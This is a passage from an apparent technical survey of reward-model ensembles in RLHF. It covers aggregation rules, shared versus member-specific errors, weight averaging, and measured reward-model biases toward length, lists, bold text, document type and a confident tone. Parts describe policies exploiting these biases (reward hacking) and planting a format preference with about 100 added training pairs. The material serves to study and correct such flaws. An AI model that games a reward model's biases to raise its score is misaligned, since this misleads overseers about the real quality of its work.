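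A spread penalty outperforms the minimum only when the members' slopes have the same sign but very different sizes. If four members have a slope of 0.1 and the fifth has a slope of 2.0, the minimum still rises by 0.1 per unit. The mean slope is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.76, so the mean minus the standard deviation falls by 0.28 per unit, and the penalty can catch the shared error.

### Unequal starting scores and combined features

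Members seldom start from the same score, and this can make the cautious rules reward padding more than the mean does. If the five members with slopes of 0.8 to 1.2 start at 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, in that order, one unit of padding brings them all to 2.0. The mean rises by 1.0, the mean minus the standard deviation by 1.14, and the minimum by 1.2. The members with the lowest starting scores reward padding most, so padding removes the disagreement between members and the penalty for it.

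A dissenter determines the minimum only while its score is the lowest. Suppose the dissenter with a slope of −0.2 starts at 1.1 and the other four members start at 0. For the first unit of padding, the minimum is the score of the member with a slope of 0.9, so it rises. The two scores meet at 0.9, and the dissenter's score is the minimum from then on. If the dissenter's scores have a higher zero point than the other members' scores, the dissenter may never have the lowest score, which is one more reason to correct the offsets before taking a minimum.

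A policy can also raise the minimum by combining features. Suppose that member 1 has a slope of −0.2 on length and 1.0 on lists, and member 2 has these slopes swapped. The minimum blocks extra length alone, which lowers member 1's score, and extra lists alone, which lower member 2's. But adding one unit of each raises both members' scores, and therefore the minimum, by 0.8. So it is not enough for each feature to lower some member's score. If scores are linear in the features, a standard result on linear inequalities implies that the minimum blocks every combination of added features only if some weighted average of the members has no positive slope on any of them, in which case that average would block every combination too.

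### Adding more members

The theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on growing ensembles assumes that the members are drawn independently from a population of reward models, for example all the models that one training procedure could produce with different seeds. Let r_∞(x, y) be the average score over that population. If the scores and the true quality are bounded, the true quality of the policy fitted to the mean of M members approaches that of the policy fitted to r_∞, at the 1/√M rate given earlier.

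If r_∞ = q + b_∞ φ, where b_∞ is the population's average slope, the limiting policy maximizes q + b_∞ φ, and an ensemble of a thousand members only estimates this wrong target more precisely than an ensemble of five.

The proof has two steps. The first limits how much a change in the reward can change the outcome. For any two reward functions r and s,

|E_π(r)[q] − E_π(s)[q]| ≤ C · sd(q) · ‖r − s‖.

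Here π(r) is the optimal policy for r at KL weight β, and sd(q) is the standard deviation of quality among the starting policy's answers. The last factor is the root-mean-square difference between the two scores on those answers. The second step uses the standard result for an average of independent draws, which puts the members' mean at a distance of about σ/√M from r_∞, where σ is the distance for a single member. The paper does this calculation for members that are right on average, but it also works when r_∞ is biased.

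The constant C may be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is about 5 billion. So the theorem establishes the limit and the rate but gives no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five under strong optimization. The theorem covers only the mean, and the paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

Which errors count as bias in this theorem depends on the population of reward models. In a finetune ensemble, the models differ only in the seed used for reward training, so r_∞ includes every quirk of their shared pretrained model. In a pretrain ensemble, the models also differ in the pretraining seed, so the quirks of a single pretraining run average out, but r_∞ still includes whatever the models learned from the text and the labels. This account is consistent with the larger gains that Eisenstein and colleagues saw from pretrain ensembles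 and with the faults that remained.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong by any amount. Suppose labellers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 10 points to every helpful answer and subtracting 10 from every refusal keeps the score difference within each pair the same, so the training loss doesn't change. Ensemble members may therefore differ in how they score helpful answers relative to refusals, in which case their scores will spread. But if they inherit the same tendency from one pretrained model, they will make the same error, and no rule for combining their scores will reveal it.

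### What disagreement can measure

The slopes in the example were known. In practice they aren't, so developers often use disagreement among the members as a sign of error. Afrin and Shihab work out which part of the error it measures. In the simplest version of their analysis, member m's error on an answer is c + u_m, where c is common to all the members and u_m is specific to one. If these parts are independent and average out to zero over the answers to a prompt, then

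variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/M

average disagreement = ((M − 1)/M) · Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one answer. The common error is missing from the second formula. Averaging over more members shrinks only the specific part, which is also the only part that disagreement measures.

In two panels of five, every member has an error variance of 1, but the members share 0.9 of it in the first panel and 0.1 in the second. The variance of the mean's error is 0.92 for the first panel and 0.28 for the second. Yet disagreement is 0.08 in the first and 0.72 in the second, which makes the first look nine times more reliable. In the example with slopes of 0.8 to 1.2, disagreement accounts for just 2% of the members' average squared error on a padded answer. With the dissenter, it accounts for 29%.

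Real disagreement contains one more term. The prompt-by-prompt offsets that remain after rescaling add to the measured disagreement without affecting which answer wins.

Afrin and Shihab then prove that members' scores alone cannot reveal the common error. Their proof uses any function h of the prompt and the answer that averages to zero over the answers to each prompt. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error changes the common error by h but leaves every score, and therefore every statistic computed from the scores, the same. For example, if five members all give a long answer one point more than a short one, the long answer may be one point better, or all five may overrate length by one point, and the scores would be the same in either case.

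No aggregation rule that uses only the members' scores can distinguish a shared preference for real quality from a shared error, no matter how many members the ensemble has. Doing so requires outside information about quality or an assumption about how the errors are structured. A counterfactual pair provides such information because its writer vouches that the two versions are equally good.

The variance of the mean's error also limits the damage that best-of-n can do. Let v be that variance, and suppose the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from any offset on the prompt, the expected excess of the chosen answer's score over its quality is at most √(2v·log n). The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the n answers, is at most twice that. With normally distributed errors and n = 32, the first bound is 2.5 points for the panel with mostly common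 error and 1.4 for the other. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises the bound by 41% for both panels. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the excess never passed 56% of its bound, and the loss never passed 12% of its bound.

### The anchor's own errors

Measuring an error that all members share requires an outside reference, often a stronger reward model or judge. Any error in the reference shifts every member's estimated error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like a shared error. It doesn't change the disagreement between members, because it cancels when they are compared with each other.

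Errors in the anchor can make the members look much more correlated than they are. If four members have fully independent errors, and the anchor has independent errors of the same variance, the estimated correlation between members is 0.5 instead of 0, and the four appear to be worth 1.6 independent members. If the anchor shares the members' mistakes, the estimate is biased downward, because the shared mistakes cancel in the comparison.

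Afrin and Shihab propose estimating the members' errors twice, each time with a different anchor, and taking the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The anchors' errors don't add to this covariance if they are independent of each other and of the members' errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single anchor gave estimates of 0.87 to 1.63 as its noise grew, while two anchors gave 0.62 throughout.

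Finding two such anchors is harder. The researchers scored the same answers with two possible anchors, reward models from the Llama and Mistral families. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two models tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Using a known correct answer avoids this problem, but only some tasks have one.

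### Six rules on the same answers

Afrin and Shihab also measured five real reward models. Three were built on DeBERTa (an older and smaller language model from Microsoft), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models wrote the answers, and a Llama reward model served as the anchor. A panel of two DeBERTa models plus the Gemma and Mistral models had an effective size of 1.56 on one language model's answers and 1.49 on the other's. This effective size is M_eff from above, adjusted for members with unequal error variances.

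An effective size of 1.5 for four members implies an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, adding members could not raise the effective size above 1.8. But the estimate relies on a single learned anchor, so noise in the anchor may account for part of the correlation. The figure is in line with Kohli's estimate of 2.2 for nine judges, which avoids this weakness by using human labels.

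A second test compared aggregation rules against known correct answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 grade-school maths problems. The researchers used 120 of the problems to fit the rules, 80 for a separate calculation and the other 120 for the test. They compared the mean, the minimum, a penalty based on the standard deviation, and a weighted mean with weights chosen to minimize the variance of the error. They also included CARE, a method designed to separate quality from influences that affect several judges at once, and the single member that looked best before the test.

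| Rule, five members, best of 32 | Correct solutions chosen, of 120 | Share correct, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 9 | 3.3% to 12.5% |
| CARE | 11 | 4.2% to 14.2% |
| Mean | 12 | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Minimum | 13 | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| Standard-deviation penalty | 13 | 5.8% to 16.7% |
| Variance-minimizing weights | 13 | 5.8% to 16.7% |

Three rules beat the mean, each by one problem, but no rule differed reliably from it. Of the 120 problems, 44 had at least one correct solution among the 32, and every rule failed to pick a correct solution for most of those 44.

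Combining all five members raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8) over a single member, averaged over all choices of that member. The effect was clearer on score inflation, which is how far the chosen solution's score exceeds its true quality after the prompt's offset is removed. Taking the mean of the five members cut inflation by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139) compared with single members. Variance-minimizing weights reduced inflation about as much as the mean, and the other rules did worse.

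Averaging reduced inflation without improving selection much, as the formulas predict if most of the error is shared by all members. It removes the errors specific to individual members that had pushed some scores too high, but the shared error still determines many of the choices.

The test is small, though, covering one task and one very weak language model, which solved only 3% of the problems in a typical attempt. With 120 test problems, a rule could be several points better than the mean without the data showing it. The policy was never trained against the scores, so the test can't show how the rules compare after long optimization. The best reason to believe the result is that it agrees with the small differences between rules that Eisenstein and colleagues found with other models, tasks and labels. In their experiments, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The cautious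 rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR, where member-specific errors were probably larger.

Guaranteeing a limit on the error takes far more data than either group had. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that needs only bounded scores and two suitable anchors, then applied it to one pair of solutions from each of the 80 maths problems they had set aside. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and n, the limit was at least as large as the largest error the scale allows. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

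They also tried using disagreement to choose training data. Over three training runs, they trained policies on the prompts where the members disagreed most and compared them with policies trained on random prompts. A separate reward model scored the policies trained on high-disagreement prompts higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, and it neither confirms nor contradicts Gleave and Irving's earlier negative result.

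### Averaging weights instead of scores

Another way to combine reward models is to average their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this with several reward models trained from one pretrained model, using different data orders and training settings. Averaging works only because the models start from the same pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough to mix. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one reward model, whereas an ensemble of M members takes M times as much.

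On TL;DR, summaries from a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against those from a policy trained with a single reward model. The same large version of Google's PaLM supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons, so any consistent preference it had would have counted as quality, as in the gold-model experiments. Even so, a separate reward model's scores for the policies rose and then collapsed during training. Averaging more models delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The comparison with ordinary score averaging used only two members, to limit computation.

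Ramé and colleagues explain the benefits of weight averaging with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. In a reward model that has learned the feature, one layer detects it and the next counts it toward the score. The feature's contribution is the product of two numbers, one for each layer, which are both 1 if the run learned the feature and both 0 if it didn't. Averaging the scores of many runs averages these products, which gives p. Averaging the models' weights instead averages each number separately before multiplying, which gives p².

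A quirk that appears in one run in five keeps 20% of its influence when developers average scores and 4% when they average weights. This fits another experiment in the paper, in which the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score average and was more accurate on summaries from new sources.

A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence either way. Ramé and colleagues see this as an advantage because weight averaging ends up "favoring the mechanisms that are consistently learned", which they expect to generalize to new data. But runs can learn a preference for length as consistently as they learn a good criterion. Ramé and colleagues note that labellers may fall back on length, bullet points or politeness. They also concede, as quoted in a news article by Montti, that the method does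 not remove every form of "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data".

In the simplified model, weight averaging can even make a shared preference relatively stronger. Suppose every run learns to reward long summaries, but only half learn to reward summaries whose numbers match the original post. Averaging scores cuts the influence of matching numbers to a half, and averaging weights cuts it to a quarter, while the preference for length keeps its full influence under both methods.

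## Preference for long answers and for lists

The best-known shared errors are preferences for long answers and for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues inferred both from the answers of policies trained against their T5 ensembles. Later researchers edited answers and scored the edited versions, which comes closer to measuring how much each member's score changes with length or formatting. They found that most reward models and judges favour lists and bold text, but that some newer reward models favour shorter answers.

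### Two studies that edited answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made counterfactual pairs of answers for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add more of the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared only the two rewritten versions, so that both answers in a pair would carry the traces of rewriting. For length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

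Four reward models scored the pairs, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3. All four were trained on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons from the company Skywork. Three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the two versions, and three people voted on each pair.

The study reports two rates. If y′ is the version with more of the feature and y the version with less, a model's skew is the share of pairs in which it prefers y′:

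skew = (1/N) · (number of pairs with r(x, y′) > r(x, y)).

The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority vote of the three people. A model's skew should be compared with the rate at which people choose y′, not with 50%, because the edit may make the answer better or worse. The miscalibration rate is at least as large as the gap between the model's skew and people's, and it can be much larger because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the skew. If a model and the voters each chose the longer version half the time, but never in the same pairs, the gap would be zero and the miscalibration rate would be 100%.

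Both rates count wins and ignore margins, so they show the direction of a preference better than its strength. The published figures are also averages over the four reward models, so they don't establish that all four share a preference. An average skew of 60% could come from two models at 80% and two at 40%, as well as from four at 60%.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for each of five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which is newer than the Skywork data above. They share a training pipeline but have different base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth, from another developer, AllenAI, is also based on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project. Most of the tests use questions with known correct answers, which serve as the anchor.

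### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is usually cited for the early finding that length correlates with the preferred label in preference data, and that reward models score long answers higher whether or not they are more helpful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the common explanation that length looks like thoroughness. It also reports a strong length bias in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Language models used as judges have the same bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, standing in for a reward model, systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

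People also tend to choose longer answers, though their preference is weaker. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of these differences may be due to useful content in the longer answers rather than to length itself.

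In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the padded version was longer but had little extra content. Their reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. People evidently thought that padding made most answers worse, so a model with no length bias should have chosen the padded version about a third of the time. The error is therefore closer to 26 percentage points, the gap between the models and people, than to 10, the gap between the models and an even split. With 100 pairs, chance could move either rate by about 10 points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 26. Length was also one of the two features on which the commercial judges differed most from people.

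Fein and colleagues tested whether length could outweigh correctness in a reward model's rankings. They used problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem from a small Llama model. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had the same Llama model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the long correct solutions to the incorrect ones as often as it preferred the original correct solutions.

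The first two numeric columns in the table give the results. The last three give correlations between score and length. The first of these is a rank correlation across all the answers in RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The other two give the average correlation among 64 answers to the same prompt, one for open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and one for GSM8K.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Correlation, all answers | Same prompt, open-ended | Same prompt, maths |
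|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It ranked most of the verbose correct solutions first, but apparently only because they were longer. The four newer models, in contrast, were 8 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose than when it was concise. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong solution in 19% of the pairs when the correct one was concise, and in 44% when it was verbose.

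Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the training data, which the developers of the newer models had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. This is plausible, but confirming it would require training the same models without the curation. Part of the penalty may also be deserved, since most readers would prefer 171 words to 477 on a grade-school problem, and the small Llama model may have introduced mistakes when it lengthened its solutions. But a long solution that is still correct should not rank below a wrong one.

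A developer could easily misjudge the sign of a slope from these correlations. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, every model's score rises with length, including the scores of the four models that penalized verbose maths solutions. But this correlation compares answers to different prompts, some of which call for long answers, whereas best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the newer models' correlations are much smaller. For the three Skywork models, they are positive on open-ended requests and close to zero on maths. Even these correlations don't control for quality. The 64 answers came from a 1-billion-parameter model, and its longer answers to open-ended requests may have been more complete.

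### Members with the same training recipe

Wherever length had more than a negligible effect on the three Skywork models' scores, the effect was in the same direction for all three. They gave lower scores to stretched maths solutions and somewhat higher scores to longer answers on open-ended requests, even though one started from Llama and two from Qwen. AllenAI's model has the same base model as Skywork's Llama model, but it gave lower scores to longer answers on open-ended requests. The training recipe therefore appears to determine the direction of the length effect more than the base model does, though five models are a small sample.

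An ensemble of the three Skywork models would include different base models, but every member would have the same length error. On maths problems, they would all push the policy towards shorter solutions, and no aggregation rule could prevent this. Adding AllenAI's model would provide a different length preference on open-ended requests, but on maths it has the same error more strongly. Choosing models from different companies is therefore not enough, because both developers tried to suppress verbosity and overcorrected.

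Adding DeBERTa would give the ensemble a model that disagrees with the other four on maths, but DeBERTa is unreliable on everything else. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 is 26%, against 70 to 89% for the others. Its scores also vary so little that they would barely affect a plain mean of raw scores. On the same benchmark, preferred answers outscore rejected ones by an average of 0.005 points with DeBERTa and 20.2 points with one of the Skywork models. Rescaling the scores would give DeBERTa more influence. Taking the minimum would then tend to keep length near its starting level, because DeBERTa gives lower scores when answers are cut and the others give lower scores when answers are padded. But a low score from DeBERTa would also set the minimum for correct solutions as readily as for incorrect ones.

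### Lists and bold text

Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models preferred the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, a far higher skew than for length. But the miscalibration was only about 15%, the lowest of the five features, because people chose the structured version about as often as the models did. If people's choices are the standard, most of the models' preference for structure is not an error.

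The training data contain the same preference in a weaker form. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, labellers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had list formatting. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% may reflect the kind of pairs being compared rather than a reward model exaggerating a habit of its labellers. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, while the edited pairs differ mainly in structure, so structure is more likely to decide the choice in the edited pairs. People also preferred structure much more strongly on the edited pairs than in the training data.

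The figure for structure is less certain because the paper's appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the plainer versions may have kept much of their structure.

Zhang and colleagues made cleaner pairs by removing a single format from an answer without changing the words. They made 200 pairs for each format and tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and six open models of several types. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the format, counting ties as half.

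| Model | Bold | Lists | Links | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Pairwise Llama 3 model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
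| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% |

Lists and bold text come closest to a shared preference. Five of the seven models clearly favoured lists, and the other two were neutral. Six favoured bold text, most of them in almost every case. The models split four to three on emojis and exclamation marks, so an ensemble of all seven would offset much of the effect of adding them. Averaging would only dilute the preference for lists, and taking the minimum score would remove it only when one of the two neutral models scored lowest.

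The source of the labels seems to explain some of the differences. Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. ArmoRM also scores several such qualities, then combines the scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format affects ratings of specific qualities less than it affects a general judgment of which answer is better. Even so, ArmoRM preferred bold text 98% of the time.

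OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. That training reduced the preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

### Planting a preference with a few pairs

A reward model can learn to prefer a format from a very small part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues started with a set of at most 71,600 comparisons and deleted every pair in which either answer contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a Llama 3 reward model on each mixture and measured how often it preferred the format.

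| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

For lists, 0.14% means no more than about 100 pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why so few are enough to plant a preference. When two answers differ only in format, training can lower the loss on that pair only by raising the score for the preferred format. In an ordinary pair, the answers differ in other ways too, and training can lower the loss by raising the score for any of those differences. The deletions also removed any pairs in which a list had lost, so the data contained no examples against the new preference. Real datasets contain such examples, so planting a preference there would probably take more pairs.

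Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons would all see the same few hundred pairs, whatever their seeds. Deleting the examples does not fully remove the preference for bold text, since the reward model in the first row slightly preferred it without having seen any in training.

Zhang and colleagues next trained policies against these reward models. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement learning step. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the pair. The starting policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, used lists and bold text in many of its answers. Training against each of the four reward models in this experiment increased its use of both, even when the reward model had been trained without any planted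 pairs. A preference for formatting that is too weak to matter on a single pair can therefore still matter over a whole training run.

A second experiment started from a policy that used less formatting and compared training on a fixed set of answers with training that kept collecting new ones. When the policy wrote new answers between rounds and the reward model scored them, one round on 20,000 prompts added about as much formatting as training on 60,000 prompts at once. Later rounds added more, and PPO also ended with more formatting than the fixed set produced. The researchers think format changes first because a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content.

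### A format the user did not ask for

A reward model can also give higher scores to a whole type of document. Wang, Shi and colleagues call this prompt-template bias in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and trace it to C(x), a constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free. In theory, C(x) depends only on the prompt. But a reward model takes the prompt and answer together as input, so it may associate the constant with the kind of text that usually follows such a prompt.

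If labellers compare technical articles only with each other, training can't correct a reward model that gives every such article five extra points. The same problem arises with the helpful answers and refusals in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' example. Suppose a policy then answers a request for an advertisement with a technical article on the right theme. If the article's content is worth about as much as that of an advertisement, the five points make the article score higher despite its wrong format.

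Wang and colleagues found such a case with a reward model based on Llama 2. The prompt asked for a simple advertising phrase about healthy eating. The reward model gave −3.01 to a technical article about a "smart health plate" and −3.15 to an actual advertisement, while a poem and two diary-like texts scored −7.5 or lower. The technical article's small lead corresponds to a 53% chance of being preferred over the advertisement. When the prompt asked for a journal entry about the night sky, the same reward model ranked a technical article last of five texts, so the bias isn't uniform. On average over the validation data, however, technical articles scored far above the other types of text.

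Wang and colleagues studied individual reward models and did not compare the models' constants, so it is an open question whether the members of an ensemble would share this bias.

### Paragraphs, exclamation marks and house styles

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured five features: length, the number of paragraph breaks, the share of words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks, and bold text. They used three reward models. GRM has 2 billion parameters and is one of the four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. FsfairX has 7 billion and is the model in Zhang and colleagues' table. INF has 70 billion.

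The clearest result comes from RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer is more stylish than the incorrect one in the easy part, and less stylish in the hard part. The table gives accuracy on both parts, then results from a separate exercise in which each reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Those results show how often the highest-scoring answer had more of a given feature than the lowest-scoring one, excluding ties.

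| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Longer | More paragraphs | More overlap with the prompt | More exclamation marks | More bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | 86.7% | 45.7% | 54.9% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| FsfairX, 7B | 88.4% | 49.8% | 63.2% | 57.4% | 54.6% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| INF, 70B | 92.8% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

All three reward models fell to about chance accuracy when the better answer was the plainer one. The drop was 41 points for the smallest model and 40 for the largest, so the largest model was more accurate on both parts but depended on style about as much. An ensemble of these three would share a strong error on such pairs.

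In the second exercise, every figure is above 50%. The preference for bold text is the most consistent, at 65 to 67% in all three models, and the preference for length is one of the least consistent. The preferences for paragraphs and for repeating the prompt's words are shared but mild. These figures aren't adjusted for quality, so some of the preferred answers may have had more paragraphs because they covered more material.

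Shinoda and colleagues also divided the pairs in an older benchmark, RewardBench, by whether the better answer had more or less of each feature. FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The gap was about one point for GRM and INF. When the pairs were divided by number of paragraphs, the gap was 18 points for FsfairX and 2 to 4 points for the other two.

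Such gaps can mislead, because the two groups of pairs may differ in other ways. FsfairX was 20 points less accurate when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, which looks like a bias toward them. But in Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs, it scored the version with exclamation marks higher only 28.5% of the time. The edited pairs are better evidence, because the two versions differ in nothing else.

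The researchers then used each reward model's choices to train Google's Gemma 2 9B with DPO. Its answers became 16% longer with GRM, 22% longer with FsfairX and 26% longer with INF, and the number of bold markers rose by 43%, 26% and 33% respectively. Bold markers per unit of length rose by 23% with GRM but only 3 to 6% with the other two, where most of the extra bold text came with the extra length. INF, which had almost no preference for the longer answer in the table, produced the longest answers after training. DPO commonly lengthens answers, so the reward models may not have caused all of the growth.

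Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the other nine, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but all five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, between 0.18 and 0.37. The correlation with the style of Llama 2 7B was negative for all three Skywork models, near zero for AllenAI's and positive for DeBERTa, so reward models with the same recipe again had correlations of the same sign.

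Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up the styles of the language models whose answers appear in their training data. This can't explain DeBERTa's correlation with Qwen2.5, because DeBERTa was trained as a reward model in 2023 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024. Answers in Qwen2.5's style may contain other features that all five reward models favour, or they may be better answers.

### When length or structure is real quality

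A slope measures error only if quality is held constant, which is hard to do for length and structure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if an answer's expected quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. The paper notes that length may not be spurious by this definition, because it correlates with several things that do matter, such as detail.

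More detail usually helps up to a point and then stops helping. Suppose that quality depends on length as q = aφ − cφ², and that the ensemble's average slope b̄ is still the credit that quality does not justify. Quality is highest at φ = a/(2c), but the mean score is highest at φ = (a + b̄)/(2c). A policy that maximizes the mean score, ignoring the KL penalty, therefore loses

b̄² / (4c)

in quality. If φ counts hundreds of words, a = 1 and c = 0.25, the best answer has 200 words and a quality of 1. With b̄ = 0.5 the policy writes 300 words, with b̄ = −0.5 it writes 100, and in both cases quality falls to 0.75. In this simple model, overcorrecting costs as much as leaving an equally large preference for length in place. Doubling the slope quadruples the loss, so most of the benefit comes from removing the larger part of the error, and exact neutrality matters less.

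The same reasoning applies to lists. Voters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked structured answers to short factual and practical questions, and a reward model that favors structure in those answers is correct. Their votes do not justify a policy that turns half of its replies into lists, as happened with the T5 ensembles, because an argument or a reply to someone in distress may be better in prose. The error in that case is favoring lists regardless of the prompt. Averaging over many prompts can hide this error, since a reward model may be right about structure on most of them and still push the policy too far on the rest.

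The voters' preferences are also an imperfect standard for judging reward models. The voters were paid participants who spent a few minutes on each study, and a tidy layout may have impressed them for the same reason that it impresses labellers. If so, the voters and the reward models share the error, and a low miscalibration rate doesn't rule it out. The votes on length are more convincing because the voters went against the habit that labellers are supposed to have. Maths solutions avoid the problem because their correctness doesn't depend on taste, but they offer little guidance on how long a reply to an open-ended question should be.

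A fixed penalty per word would also be too crude for reward models whose preference for length varies with the kind of prompt. It would reduce padding on open-ended requests, but on maths it would add to the penalty these models already give long answers. Penalizing length can affect other features of the answers too. When Lamparth and colleagues did so during training, the answers became shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

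## Preference for a confident tone

Reward models tend to score an answer higher when it sounds certain, whether or not it is right. Researchers have tested this by adding hedges, such as "I'm not entirely sure", and by attaching confidence ratings to answers. The preference appeared in nearly every test, even in reward models that differ in how they score length and formatting.

### How a score should treat a hedge

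A confident tone is not always a fault, since a right answer is more useful without needless doubt. Fein and colleagues describe how a reward model that can do the task should rank four versions of an answer:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

A hedge makes a correct answer worse, because the reader may check it needlessly or discard it, but it improves a wrong answer by warning the reader to look elsewhere. If a correct answer and a wrong one carry the same hedge, the correct one is still better.

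An experiment with users gives rough numbers for this ranking. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities. Participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about 10% of the time when it contained a hedge. In later versions of the experiment, new participants earned one point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Under that scoring, the first group's reliance rates give an average of about 0.9 points for a confident right answer, 0.1 for a hedged right answer, −0.1 for a hedged wrong answer and −0.9 for a confident wrong answer, which matches the ranking. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a training reward with similar incentives, penalizing confident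 wrong answers and unsure right ones, but such a reward requires known correct answers.

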